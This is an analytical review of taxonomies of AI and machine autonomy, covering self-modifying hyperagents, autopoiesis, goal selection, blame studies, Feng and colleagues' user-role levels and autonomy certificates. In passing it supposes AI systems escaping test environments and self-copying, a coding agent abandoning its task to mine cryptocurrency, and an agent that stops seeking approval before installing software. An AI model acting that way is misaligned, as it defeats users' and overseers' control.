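Higher scores alone do not show that the editing improved, as *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out about such systems generally. In the hyperagents study, researchers tested the editing separately by moving programs that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards to a new task, grading answers to mathematics olympiad problems. They froze the editing part and gave it 50 rounds to produce a good grader.

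The original editing part had a median gain of 0. The evolved editing part gained 0.62, even when it started from the original task code. Moving only the evolved task code gave 0.10. Some of the 0.62 must come from learning the answer format, since the wrong format was again the reason for the starting score of zero, but the original editing part typically failed to fix even that. This is good evidence that the editing procedure itself had improved.

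The evolved programs had built a record of past scores and a memory for notes. In one note, a program recorded that an early version had been too harsh on papers and that a later correction had made it too lenient. These additions seem to have provided mainly a head start. After 200 rounds in which they could keep changing their editing part, the transferred programs reached 0.64 and programs starting from scratch reached 0.61, again without a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

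The tasks, scoring, language model and number of rounds all stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. The paper states that "every implemented system has some fixed boundary" and gives hardware and objectives as examples.

A hyperagent is hard to distinguish from the rule-changing thermostat by order alone, because both alter the way they make later changes. But the thermostat can change only two numbers, whereas the hyperagent can change any line of its own Python code. How much of itself a system can change probably matters more than how many layers of rules it has.

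### Weights, prompts and tools

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger and colleagues, 2025) presents one of a group of methods that use data a model generated to update its weights, which the Darwin Gödel Machine left frozen. Changing weights is not necessarily the deeper form of self-reconfiguration, because a model can retrain itself every day by one unchanging method, just as the self-adjusting thermostat always adjusts itself in the same way.

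*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a robot controlled by a frozen language model. The only lasting changes are to the text of the model's harness, the instructions and software around it. The agent mostly learned to pack more robot commands into fewer requests to the model. Because the changes are in readable text, the researchers could check each one before keeping it. People can follow this kind of self-reconfiguration step by step, which is a problem for any taxonomy that allows self-reconfiguration only at levels where systems are opaque.

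In most of these experiments, people decide what counts as better. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), researchers gave language models tools for editing their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and let each model define "improvement" and decide when to stop. The results generally depended more on the model than on whether the researchers had asked for improvement or for happiness, so the models' standards for improvement seem to have come from their frozen weights.

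As a criterion for autonomy, self-reconfiguration concerns changes a system makes while in use. The best agent from a Darwin Gödel Machine run has stopped changing by the time a developer gives it to customers. Live-SWE-Agent, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), comes closer to meeting the criterion because it rewrites its own tools while working on a software problem.

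*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) proposes a stricter test for recursive self-improvement, which a system passes if a change it keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. Many systems that search for better programs or agents fail this test because their rules for proposing and selecting changes stay largely fixed. The hyperagents pass it in the laboratory, but *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* found in July 2026 that no deployed system had convincingly reached Yampolskiy's strong level.

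### Does the "autopoietic" level deserve its name?

Gipiškis and colleagues call the highest of their six levels "autopoietic". The biologists Maturana and Varela coined the term autopoiesis for the way living things continually produce their own components. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, explains it with a cell. The cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats. These fold and assemble into working parts, including the membrane, but only in the right chemical surroundings. The membrane maintains those surroundings by controlling what enters and leaves, which keeps the metabolism going.

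Each part of this cycle depends on the others, and together they produce the whole. Jaeger calls this organisational closure, meaning that the structures that direct the cell's chemistry are themselves products of that chemistry. The cell is still open to its surroundings, since it needs a constant supply of food and energy.

Gipiškis and colleagues require much less. A system moves from their fifth level to their sixth if it can either copy itself unaided or modify itself. Copying is a poor test of autopoiesis. A computer virus copies itself but does not produce the processor or electricity it needs, while a mature nerve cell maintains itself for decades and does not normally divide.

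Self-modification is also a poor test of autonomy. Some versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent damaged their own code so badly that they could no longer edit anything. A fixed search loop outside the agent discarded those versions and continued with others, so the agent did not have to keep itself in working order as a cell does.

Lodwich suggests that vacuum cleaners and their users together form a system that reproduces vacuum cleaners, since people keep buying and making them. By the same reasoning, an AI program might count as self-producing if the system's boundary is widened to include its developers, chip factories and power stations. But the vacuum cleaner would then qualify just as well as the program, so the label would be little help in describing either.

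"Self-modifying or self-replicating" would be a plainer name for the sixth level. It would also fit the purpose of the ladder, because Gipiškis and colleagues worry that such systems could escape a restricted test environment and copy themselves, a risk that does not depend on whether the system resembles a cell.

### Jaeger's argument and a reply

Jaeger argues that autopoiesis makes an organism an agent, and that today's algorithms lack it. A cell exists only as long as it keeps producing itself, so it has a goal of its own, to stay alive. People give an algorithm its objective, its instructions and the computer it runs on. On this view, a program that rewrites its own code still serves a goal that people set.

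The design of computers also makes self-reconfiguration difficult. Engineers separate software from hardware so that one machine can run many programs. Cells have no such separation, because their genes code for the enzymes that read them. A hyperagent can rewrite its Python code, but that code does not build the processor that runs it.

Jaeger concedes that algorithms can imitate autopoiesis. Researchers have created self-producing patterns in cellular automata (grids like the Game of Life) and in programs whose operations can redefine the program's own rules. But Jaeger thinks such a simulation would almost certainly not be alive or capture everything an organism can do. For example, a simulated cell might repair its simulated membrane, but it could do nothing about a failing power supply in the computer running it.

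One could object that organisms also have fixed outermost rules, since a cell cannot change the laws of chemistry any more than a hyperagent can change its processor. Jaeger answers that physical laws allow a cell to build many different structures, and that the cell's own organisation determines which ones it builds. A critic could say much the same of a hyperagent, since the rules of Python allow it to write many different programs. The disagreement is then about where the organisation came from. People wrote the first hyperagent, but a cell does not create its starting organisation either, since it inherits it from its parent cell. Jaeger still has the stronger case on physical self-production, which a hyperagent cannot achieve by editing code.

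People who rank machines have a better reply, which is that technical autonomy never required autopoiesis. A machine can be more or less independent in carrying out a task even if people assigned the task and built its hardware. Jaeger accepts that algorithms can have "a certain degree of autonomy", meaning they can select among tasks or objectives without direct human intervention.

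## Where the criteria fail to separate autonomy from automation

If a machine can have some autonomy without being alive, something should distinguish it from a machine that is merely automatic. Output indeterminacy, adaptivity and self-reconfiguration would do this if plainly automatic devices had none of them and more independent systems had at least one. Devices and systems that break this pattern are easy to find.

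### Five cases

A calculator stores nothing from one sum to the next. A slot machine draws its symbols at random each time a player presses the button. A self-tuning controller, such as the ship's autopilot described earlier, adjusts its own settings. A chess program searches a fixed number of moves ahead and always plays the same move in the same position.

The fifth case is an AI agent with frozen weights. It always picks the most probable token and runs on software with repeatable arithmetic. Its user gives it an isolated copy of a large program with 40 failing tests and leaves it alone for a day. The agent decides which files to read, writes fixes, runs the tests and drops ideas that don't work. Given the same copy again, it would do the same things in the same order.

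In the table, the input is everything a system receives for one use: a sum, a button press, the ship's deviation from its course, a chess position, or an assignment with its files. The last column gives each system's level on Simmler and Frischknecht's ladder.

| System | Output varies for the same input | Adapts in operation | Reconfigures itself | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | No | No | No | 1 |
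| Slot machine | Yes | No | No | 3 |
| Self-tuning autopilot | Yes, as its settings change | Yes | Yes, its parameters | 4 |
| Chess program | No | No | No | 2 |
| Frozen agent | No | No | No | 2 |

The slot machine and the autopilot are false positives, since both are ordinary automation and both meet at least one criterion. The agent is a false negative. It works for a day without help and meets none of them, and on the ladder it ranks below the slot machine. (The autopilot is at level 4 only if one accepts that learning makes a system untraceable. An engineer who can follow its calculations would find that it fits no level.)

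Calling these results errors assumes an independent standard, which here is the definition of technical autonomy as how independently a machine determines the way it carries out its task. The agent determines much of how it repairs the program, while the slot machine determines nothing about how it runs a game of chance. The chess program is a harder case because it finds moves that nobody wrote down, but does so by a method its programmers fixed. People could reasonably disagree about whether that makes it autonomous.

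The agent and the calculator score the same on all three criteria, so no way of combining the criteria can separate them. Counting the agent's use of earlier test results as adaptivity would change its score on that criterion, but then the calculator that stores its last operation would count as adaptive too.

Another response is to deny that the agent is independent. In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, Tollon takes up an argument by Alterman (2000), who divides a system's life into two stages. People prepare the system in a "getting ready" stage, and then it runs. If it hits an error, people return it to the first stage, repair it and run it again. Alterman therefore thinks most of the credit for an intelligent system belongs to people and machine jointly, and Tollon concludes that designers should not call such systems autonomous.

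Judging an agent by its one successful run can be misleading. If the developer restarted it six times with better instructions, some of the credit for its repairs belongs to the developer. But a human employee can work independently even though that work depends on years of teaching. How much the agent can do once it is running still matters to its user.

### Selecting goals

Covrigaru and Lindsay argued that a deterministic system can be autonomous. In their account, an autonomous system differs from an automated one because it has several top-level goals and can choose which to pursue next. A goal is top-level if it is not just a step towards another.

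Some goals should also be homeostatic, meaning the system has to keep a condition true instead of achieving something once. A son asked to do the dishes is finished when the sink is empty, but a maid told to make sure there are always clean dishes in the cupboard is never finished.

A system can be autonomous without inventing its own goals. Someone who chooses between watching television and going to the cinema makes an autonomous decision, although both options already existed. Acquiring new goals doesn't by itself make a system autonomous. The operating system UNIX acquires a new goal whenever a user starts a program, and Covrigaru and Lindsay expect most people to agree that UNIX is not autonomous.

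This criterion removes both false positives. The slot machine has no goals to choose between, and the autopilot has only one, to hold its course. The chess program also fails the criterion, because it can only play chess.

The agent also fails the requirement, because repairing the program is its only top-level goal and everything it chooses between is a subgoal. The same software would have met the requirement if the user had given it three unrelated assignments, including one to keep a website running, and let it choose the order. The result therefore depends on how much work the user hands over.

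A very simple device could also pass. Suppose a climate unit keeps both temperature and humidity within limits but can correct only one at a time, and always starts with whichever is further off. It has two independent homeostatic goals and selects between them. Covrigaru and Lindsay could fairly answer that the unit has very little autonomy, because they treat autonomy as a matter of degree and list nine other characteristics that contribute to it, such as surviving in varied conditions and showing a range of complex responses. But in that case, selecting goals is not enough by itself to separate autonomy from automation.

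### Deciding about tasks

*Balancing Autonomy and Alignment* (Händler, 2023) presents a taxonomy for systems in which several language-model agents work together. It distinguishes automation, defined as carrying out tasks without human input, from autonomy, defined as making "decisions about tasks" without human intervention.

The taxonomy has three levels of autonomy. A static system follows rules and mechanisms its architects built in. An adaptive system can adjust how it operates, but only within a framework its architects provided. In a self-organizing system, the agents figure out for themselves how to organize the work.

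This line sorts the five cases sensibly. The agent divides its assignment into tasks and chooses their order, while the calculator and the slot machine decide nothing about tasks. The autopilot adjusts its settings within a fixed procedure, which resembles the adaptive level, but it doesn't decide what needs doing.

An agent's level can depend on details its user never sees. Suppose the developers had scripted the agent to read a failing test, search for the cause, edit the file and run the test again, 40 times over. It might repair just as many tests in the same unsupervised day, but it would be at the static level. Händler measures independence from the system's architects and treats the user's influence separately, so a system can count as self-organizing even if its user corrects it every few minutes.

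The main drawback is that the boundary between a task and a step within a task is vague. Repairing test 17 could be either. The chess program decides which lines of play to examine more deeply, and if examining a line is a task, the program makes decisions about tasks. Whoever describes the system has some freedom to decide what counts as a task, much as they have some freedom to choose the variables used to assess adaptivity. Even so, the distinction between tasks and steps comes closest to the definition of technical autonomy.

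### Changing one's own purpose

ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI concepts and terms, defines autonomy much more strictly. Gipiškis and colleagues quote its requirement that a system be "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. None of the five systems can do this. The autopilot can change how it steers but not where the ship is going, and the agent works on the program it received.

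The standard grades automation on a separate scale, from no automation to full automation, where a system can perform its entire mission without external intervention. The agent and a driverless taxi could therefore both be fully automated without being autonomous. This is probably the clearest separation of the two concepts, because it treats carrying out a mission as automation and reserves autonomy for systems that can change their mission.

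Almost every deployed system counts as non-autonomous under this definition, so it cannot rank them. A calculator and an agent that works alone for a day are both non-autonomous. Even hyperagents, experimental programs that could rewrite all of their own code, fall into this category because they worked towards scores that researchers had chosen.

The word "intended" also means that a coding agent that abandoned its assignment and used the computer to mine cryptocurrency would come closer to autonomy than one that did as its user asked. Unless the developers wanted a system that picks its own purposes, autonomy in this sense is a kind of malfunction. This sense of autonomy may suit readers worried about losing control of AI systems, but it would be little use to someone comparing products. The word "capable" makes testing difficult too, because an assessor might see a system change its goal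 but could hardly prove that a system never would.

### Five functions of an autonomous agent

Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, describes an architecture with five functions:

- Perception extracts relevant information from what the sensors report.
- Reflection builds a model of the surroundings and keeps it up to date.
- Goal management chooses which goals to pursue in the current situation.
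- Planning works out how to achieve them.
- Self-adaptation adjusts the system's behaviour, and the handling of goals and plans, through learning and reasoning.

An autonomous agent does at least one of the following: it interprets its readings, changes its goals, or works out what to do as it runs. Sifakis calls a thermostat automated because its readings need no interpretation, its goals never change, and its engineers specified in advance exactly when it switches the heating on and off.

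A chess-playing robot has no such complete set of instructions, so it must plan during the game. Sifakis describes planning as a search through the possible states of the surroundings. The agent controls some changes between states but not others, such as the opponent's moves. A good plan reaches the target and avoids bad states whatever happens outside the agent's control. Only goals and planning are difficult for the chess robot, because it can see the whole board and the position is unambiguous. A self-driving car needs all five functions.

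The chess program and the AI agent therefore pass, while the calculator and the slot machine fail. But the autopilot probably passes too, because it uses recent data to estimate how strongly the ship responds to the rudder, and Sifakis counts estimating parameters as part of self-adaptation. If one function were enough, a post-office machine that reads handwritten addresses would also count as autonomous, even if it only dropped each envelope into a preset tray.

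The criteria would also rank some chess programs as less autonomous near the end of a game, when they play perfectly. Programmers have worked out the result of perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces and stored the results in tables. A program that uses these tables plans its moves in the middle of the game and looks them up near the end. A defender of the criteria could accept the lower ranking, since Sifakis treats autonomy as a way of handling complexity, and a position with a known answer is no longer complex.

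### Acting on one's own reasons

In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker and Kim (2019) draw on Kant's moral philosophy to argue that an autonomous action must have both a physical explanation, such as the workings of a brain or a circuit, and an explanation based on the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite has only a physical explanation, because it would be unreasonable to suppose that the mosquito deliberated. A hiccup also has only a physical explanation, but holding one's breath to stop the hiccups is an action.

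An agent's reasons for acting must be coherent, though they need not be good, and Hooker and Kim argue that this requirement has ethical implications. If a reason justifies an action for one agent, it must justify the same action for every agent in the same position. Suppose an ambulance uses its siren on routine trips to save time. If all ambulances did so, other drivers would ignore sirens, and using them would no longer save time. The reason is therefore self-defeating and cannot explain the action. Hooker and Kim conclude that a truly autonomous machine cannot act unethically.

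Under the opacity criterion, the ladder ranks a machine as more autonomous when people cannot trace what it does. Hooker and Kim instead consider transparency and explainability essential to autonomy, because the machine must be able to give a coherent reason for everything it does. They regard the output of a robot's neural network as a cause of the robot's behaviour rather than a reason for it, although they allow that a network could also supply reasons.

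Four of the five systems clearly fail this test. The AI agent is a doubtful case, because it can write that it changed a function to handle negative numbers, which is a coherent reason. For the agent to pass, it would still have to be reasonable to attribute that reason to it, rather than treat the sentence as one more output. The agent would also have to be able to check its reasons against the ethical principles, which Hooker and Kim think would be extremely hard to build into a machine.

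Under this definition, a burglar who plans a theft for months does not act autonomously, and neither does a weapon that chooses to attack civilians. The definition thus excludes cases where people most want a word for what the agent is doing. Hooker and Kim call it independence, and they want AI standards to consider both independence and autonomy. Ranking machines by independence, as the ladder does, therefore requires a scale that their account does not provide.

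The philosopher Wheeler, in the handbook chapter *Autonomy*, distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. The milder kind requires only that people cede significant control to a system within its area of work, which is close to the definition of automation. An AI agent meets this requirement, but so does an autopilot, since the crew no longer steer.

For the stronger kind, Wheeler starts with three questions from Boden (1996). Has the system's own experience shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour? Did those mechanisms emerge from within the system, as flocking emerges when simulated birds follow a few simple rules about their neighbours? Can the system reflect on the mechanisms and change them? The answer to each question is a matter of degree, and higher scores mean more autonomy.

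The frozen agent is hard to score on experience. For Boden, agents that start out identical become individuals as they learn different things. Copies of a frozen model diverge only through what is in their current context. The agent would score higher if its training counted as experience, but every copy has the same training.

Wheeler thinks even high scores on all three criteria would fall short of full autonomy, which requires an agent to arrive at its own life-plan and revise it in light of experience and evidence. All five systems fail this test, and it is unclear how anyone would apply it to a machine. Wheeler acknowledges that it raises unsolved problems, such as what makes a plan the agent's own and whether the agent would have to be conscious.

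| Dividing line | Calculator | Slot machine | Autopilot | Chess program | Frozen agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects among top-level goals | No | No | No | No | Only with several assignments |
| Makes decisions about tasks | No | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Can change its own domain of use or goal | No | No | No | No | No |
| Performs at least one of five functions | No | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
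| Acts on its own coherent reasons | No | No | No | No | Doubtful |
| Forms and revises its own life-plan | No | No | No | No | No |

The more demanding definitions also conflict with the ladder over safety. Simmler and Frischknecht expect machines with more autonomy to need more monitoring. Hooker and Kim think true autonomy would protect people from machines that are merely independent. Wheeler suggests, more tentatively, that a machine able to reflect on the consequences of its actions and revise its plans might avoid some of the harm that simpler systems cause, if it understood and cared about people. They don't really contradict each other, because they use "autonomy" for different properties. But someone who saw only the word "autonomous" in a safety document could draw opposite conclusions from it.

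### Does the ladder measure ignorance?

Opacity and output indeterminacy both depend partly on the observer, as in the examples of the bank's secret formula and the shared chatbot server. Researchers are developing interpretability tools that help people see how a neural network gets from input to output. If one of these tools let anyone trace every step of the frozen agent's work, the agent would drop from level 2 to level 1, alongside the calculator, even though the agent itself had not changed.

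A system's level could also rise for a similar reason. If a manufacturer lost the only documentation for a simple controller, users might no longer be able to trace what the controller did, and it would move from level 1 to level 2. Similarly, the slot machine is at level 3 for a player but level 1 for an inspector who knows its program, its seed and the number of draws so far.

This is a serious objection if the levels are supposed to describe machines. Simmler and Frischknecht can reply that they aimed to classify collaborations between people and machines by their "most fundamental socially perceived characteristics", because perception affects whom people hold responsible. They accept that a taxonomy with another purpose might need other dimensions. They also warn readers not to infer from words such as "autonomy" and "indeterminism" that technology can meet the philosophical requirements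 as humans do.

On this view, the tool should lower the agent's level, just as repeatable arithmetic lowers a chatbot's, because both make errors easier to investigate.

The reply works well for traceability, but it does not fit everything Simmler and Frischknecht say about their autonomy axis. They introduce the axis by asking how much freedom a technology has when it completes its task, and an interpretability tool does not reduce that freedom. The reply also leaves open whose view decides the level. A simpler solution would be to report traceability separately instead of counting the lack of it as autonomy.

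### What people blame

If the levels describe how people perceive systems and assign responsibility, experiments can test them. In the St. Gallen experiments, people saw more agency in systems described as adaptive, but this does not show that they would also blame those systems more.

Researchers in Switzerland asked 799 students who was criminally responsible in four cases. In one, a train derailed, killing five people and injuring 15. The others involved a badly parked car that blocked a fire exit, a hospital that misjudged how urgently a pregnant woman needed care, and an insult in a customer-service chat. Nobody intended any harm. The students could choose several culprits from a list that included the user, the company using the system, the programmer, the software company and the machine itself, or answer that nobody was responsible.

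Each case had four versions. In the first version of the derailment, the driver was inattentive and no technology was involved. In the second, an autopilot made a mistake that the driver should have corrected. In the third, the autopilot was wrongly programmed and the driver could not intervene. The fourth was like the third, except that the autopilot had developed further by learning from data it collected. The last two versions have the same degree of automation, so comparing them tests the effect of learning.

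The degree of automation had a stronger effect than learning did. When automation was high, the students blamed a wider range of parties, especially companies. Learning seemed to make their choices more arbitrary. The researchers found no clear gap in which nobody was responsible, but blame shifted between parties.

This is a problem for the ladder, because responsibility was one of the main reasons for giving technical autonomy its own axis. In these cases, the students' judgments depended more on who did what than on whether the machine could learn. But the survey tested only one of the ladder's four properties, and students reading short descriptions may judge differently from a court. The more arbitrary answers could even support a separate axis, if they mean that people find it harder to assign responsibility when a machine learns.

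*Hazardous machinery* (2024) reports three experiments on blame for accidents. In the first two, participants attributed more agency and blame to machines described as "autonomous robots" than to those described simply as "machines". The second experiment found no evidence that this was because people thought the robots could feel. In the third, which involved a military robot and a civilian's death, participants attributed more agency and blame to a more sophisticated robot than to a less sophisticated one.

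Participants assigned extra blame to the robot, but in the first and third experiments they blamed the humans responsible for safe operation about equally whichever machine was involved. Tollon would probably approve of this result, having argued that autonomy and moral responsibility should be kept separate. In Tollon's example, a drone flies autonomously to a target that a person chose, and kills civilians because the person chose wrongly.

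The effect of the description is the more troubling result for the ladder. The description replaced "machine" with "robot" and also added "autonomous", so it is unclear how much each word contributed. But if such labels change how people perceive a machine, publishing a high autonomy level could do the same, and a ladder based on perception would then partly produce the perceptions it was meant to classify.

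Meier, Wylie and Laham point out in *Who's to Blame?* that most earlier research on blame looked at a single agent or at a machine under human supervision. That research is therefore a poor guide to cases where a person and a machine both act independently, such as when a developer and an AI agent each change the same program and the two changes together make it fail.

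## Ranking by human role and by several separate scales

If a program fails after a developer and an AI agent have both changed it, an investigator will want to know what the developer could have seen and stopped. A role-based ladder covers this because it ranks a system by what it leaves for a human to do, whereas Simmler and Frischknecht's four questions are all about the machine.

### Five roles for the user

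*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without its user's involvement. The user is the person or other AI agent that makes the initial request. The paper names each of its five levels after the user's role.

The paper uses one request to illustrate all five levels. A user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since the release of ChatGPT, and shares a computer with an agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents.

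| Level | User's role | Control the user keeps | What the agent does with the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work; the agent acts only on request or with approval | Suggests search terms and summarises reports the user has found |
| 2 | Collaborator | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time | Drafts a plan, then reads reports while the user analyses data |
| 3 | Consultant | Can give advice, request changes and pause the agent, but may be unable to take over | Does most of the work and asks which topics to explore further |
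| 4 | Approver | Approves important actions, and can choose in advance which ones need approval | Picks its own datasets and asks only when it gets stuck or needs permission |
| 5 | Observer | Can read the activity log and use an emergency off switch | Delivers a finished report without asking anything |

The order resembles that of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. Levels 3 and 4 differ the least. A level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the final report, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it.

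Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will stop paying attention and approve everything. A user who approves everything is an observer in practice, but the agent stays at level 4 because the level describes the agent's design.

### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues keep the model, tools and environment the same at all five levels to show that developers can choose how autonomous an agent is separately from how capable it is. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a much weaker one run unattended on a simple job.

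They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

Treating autonomy as a separate decision lets developers choose the level that suits a task, instead of always building the highest level the model can manage. Level 1 may be best for someone learning a skill, or for expert work in which mistakes have serious consequences. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They allow exceptions, such as an agent in a sealed test environment or a task so complex that a user's interventions would make the result worse.

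Developers can lower an agent's autonomy level more freely than they can raise it. They can add an approval step to any agent, but removing the user from an agent that keeps making mistakes won't make it useful.

### What the five roles leave out

Adaptivity and output indeterminacy do not affect a system's level on this ladder. The frozen agent that spends a day repairing 40 failing tests is at level 2 on Simmler and Frischknecht's ladder, below a slot machine. On this one, it is at level 4 if it can stop to ask for approval, and at level 5 if its user can only watch it or switch it off. Adding random sampling or nightly weight updates would not change its level as long as the user kept the same controls.

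Ranking by human role avoids several of the earlier disputes. An assessor doesn't have to decide how much history counts as input, or whether a stored parameter belongs to the system's state. Users can often work out the level themselves from the controls they have.

But a machine can run without help and still determine very little about how it does its task, as the post-office machine that reads addresses does. If that machine counts as an agent at all and gives staff no control except an off switch, it is at level 5, alongside an agent that plans and carries out a whole research project.

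The ladder also doesn't show whether an agent will behave the same way next month. This matters especially at level 4, where the user relies on the agent to recognise which actions need approval. Suppose an agent learns from its user's answers and, after 50 approvals, stops asking before it installs software. It now makes a decision the user used to make. An assessor who checked the agent only on its first day would miss this change, so adaptivity can matter even to someone who cares only about the human's role.

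### Certificates and assisted tests

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would apply to a particular combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. The issuer could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluation group METR, or a company.

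The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a given level, such as level 3, and no higher. Autonomy cases are based on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a given setting. The issuer would run its own private tests, then either grant the certificate or ask for a revised agent or a better case. The certificate would be stored with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents could read it.

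One use of the levels is putting together teams of agents. If every agent were at level 1, they would all wait for instructions, but if all were at level 5, they might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or debug the team.

Certificates could also improve companies' safety frameworks, some of which treat an agent's ability to earn money by itself as a warning sign. A level 4 agent might avoid triggering this warning only because it needs one click of approval, even though in practice it is about as risky as a level 5 agent that does trigger it.

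A developer who changed the agent's technical specification or its environment would have to renew the certificate. For example, a new tool that can alter a database creates new situations in which the agent might need approval. An agent that writes its own tools during a job changes its own specification, so on a strict reading its certificate could lapse within minutes. The issuer could instead certify limits on what the agent may change, but it would then have to assess self-reconfiguration, one of the properties that the ladder leaves out.

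Feng and colleagues suggest using an "assisted evaluation" to determine an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and counts as level 5 if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. If it falls short, a helper gives approvals and refusals, as a level 4 user would. The helper becomes more involved in later rounds, until the agent reaches the threshold. The help it needed determines its level.

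This test mixes autonomy with capability. Suppose an agent completes 65% of the tasks alone and 85% with approvals. It is at level 5 with a 60% threshold and at level 4 with an 80% threshold. A better model with the same user controls might reach level 5 at either threshold. The procedure is only a sketch, and a certificate issuer would probably also need to inspect the controls directly.

### The case against any single ladder

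Some researchers think no single scale can work, whether it ranks machines or human roles. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), point out that "autonomy" has two everyday meanings. It can mean self-sufficiency, which is the ability to take care of oneself, or self-directedness, which is freedom from outside control.

A machine's abilities can differ from the freedom people give it. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed. A large team of engineers directed them closely because a mistake would have been so costly. People can also give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. A single level cannot record both ability and freedom. Feng and colleagues' definition is mostly about freedom, so they can treat autonomy as a design decision.

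Bradshaw and colleagues list seven objections to levels, some of which are complaints about design advice. For instance, they say levels don't help engineers build machines that work well in a team with people. That is a fair criticism of levels as a design method, but it is weaker when levels are used to classify systems.

Their objection that matters most for ranking is that levels "aren't consistently ordinal", because it isn't always clear which of two actions is more autonomous. Feng and colleagues' ladder can have this problem too. Suppose an agent works all day without asking its user anything, but has a button that lets the user take over. It asks as little as a level 5 agent, but gives its user as much control as a level 2 collaborator. The ladder is based on the assumption that agents that ask less also give their users less control, but developers don't have to build them that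 way.

Bradshaw and colleagues also report that a task force of the US Defense Science Board advised the Department of Defense to stop debating how to define autonomy levels. It reasoned that a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and that the human and computer can divide the work differently for each. A drone might hold its altitude automatically while an operator chooses where to point the camera, and both arrangements might change a minute later.

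Among other criticisms, Porter and colleagues call single ladders rigid because each level bundles characteristics together, which leaves many possible systems without a distinct classification. Simmler and Frischknecht's ladder, for example, omits 11 of the 16 possible combinations.

A single scale also lacks detail. Carmakers use terms such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" because of regulatory uncertainty about where Level 3 begins. A low level can also make a system seem low-risk even when other characteristics, such as a rapidly changing environment, make the system very hard for a person to supervise.

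Levels also mean different things in different sectors. A Level 3 car needs a person who is ready to take over, but a Level 3 ship in one maritime scheme does not. Standards bodies could in principle fix this by agreeing on common definitions. Rigidity is harder to fix, because any scheme with only a few levels leaves out most combinations.

### What a single level is good for

Even critics such as Porter and colleagues accept that levels help with comparison and planning. In *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, Pittman (2024) presents both Bradshaw and colleagues' objections to levels and the work of researchers who consider levels necessary for comparison. Pittman adds that anyone who distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous systems is already using levels.

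Pittman also considers people who encounter an unfamiliar machine and need to judge how independently it can act. They usually don't know its goals or design, so they couldn't fill in a detailed profile. Pittman proposes comparing the machine's observed actions with a table of human actions and converting the difference into a level from 1 to 5. People in this position do need a quick estimate, but the method is only an outline, and it is unclear why acting differently from a person should indicate more or less autonomy.

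Levels are easier to justify for comparing systems than for planning their development. A driver mainly needs to know whether it is safe to look away from the road, and can learn that from one well-defined number. Used as a plan, however, levels imply that developers should always aim for the next one up. An article on the driving levels in Technology and Society argues that a scheme with only one direction, and no view on whether the destination is desirable, "makes for a poor roadmap". The Defense Science Board had reached a similar conclusion about military roadmaps. Porter and colleagues also warn that a higher score on their own scales isn't necessarily better.

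### Profiles with three and four scales

A profile gives a system a separate score on each of several scales. An early example is ALFUS, a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for robots and uncrewed vehicles. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume II* (Huang and Messina, 2007) describes metrics along three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity and independence from humans. NIST divides mission complexity into groups such as collaboration, planning and situation awareness.

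A remote-controlled robot searching a collapsed building and a mower cutting a fenced lawn unattended would score differently on the three axes. The robot has the harder mission and environment, and the mower has more independence. However, roboticlab.eu's *Autonomy levels*, a robotics course page, describes ALFUS as a way of combining several metrics into an autonomy level. Combining them requires deciding how much independence makes up for an easy environment.

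Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose four scales for AI agents, each from 0 to 5:

- Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction, on a scale adapted from the driving levels.
- Efficacy is how much the agent can affect its environment, adjusted for how much that environment matters to people.
- Goal complexity runs from having no goal, through balancing many subgoals, to generating new goals without limit.
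- Generality runs from no ability in any domain, through a single specialised task, to the full range of human cognitive tasks.

They rate four systems, all of them now old, including the Go-playing program AlphaGo and Waymo's self-driving car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
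| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude scores at least as high as ChatGPT on every scale and higher on three, so it ranks above ChatGPT however the scales are weighted. Claude and the Waymo car both rank above AlphaGo for the same reason. The other three pairs cannot be ranked without weights. For example, the Waymo car scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel see keeping the scores separate as useful in practice because each informs a different decision. Autonomy indicates how closely people should monitor an agent, and efficacy indicates how strict its safety requirements should be. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check that the agent is doing what people want. Generality helps determine whether rules for a single sector are enough.

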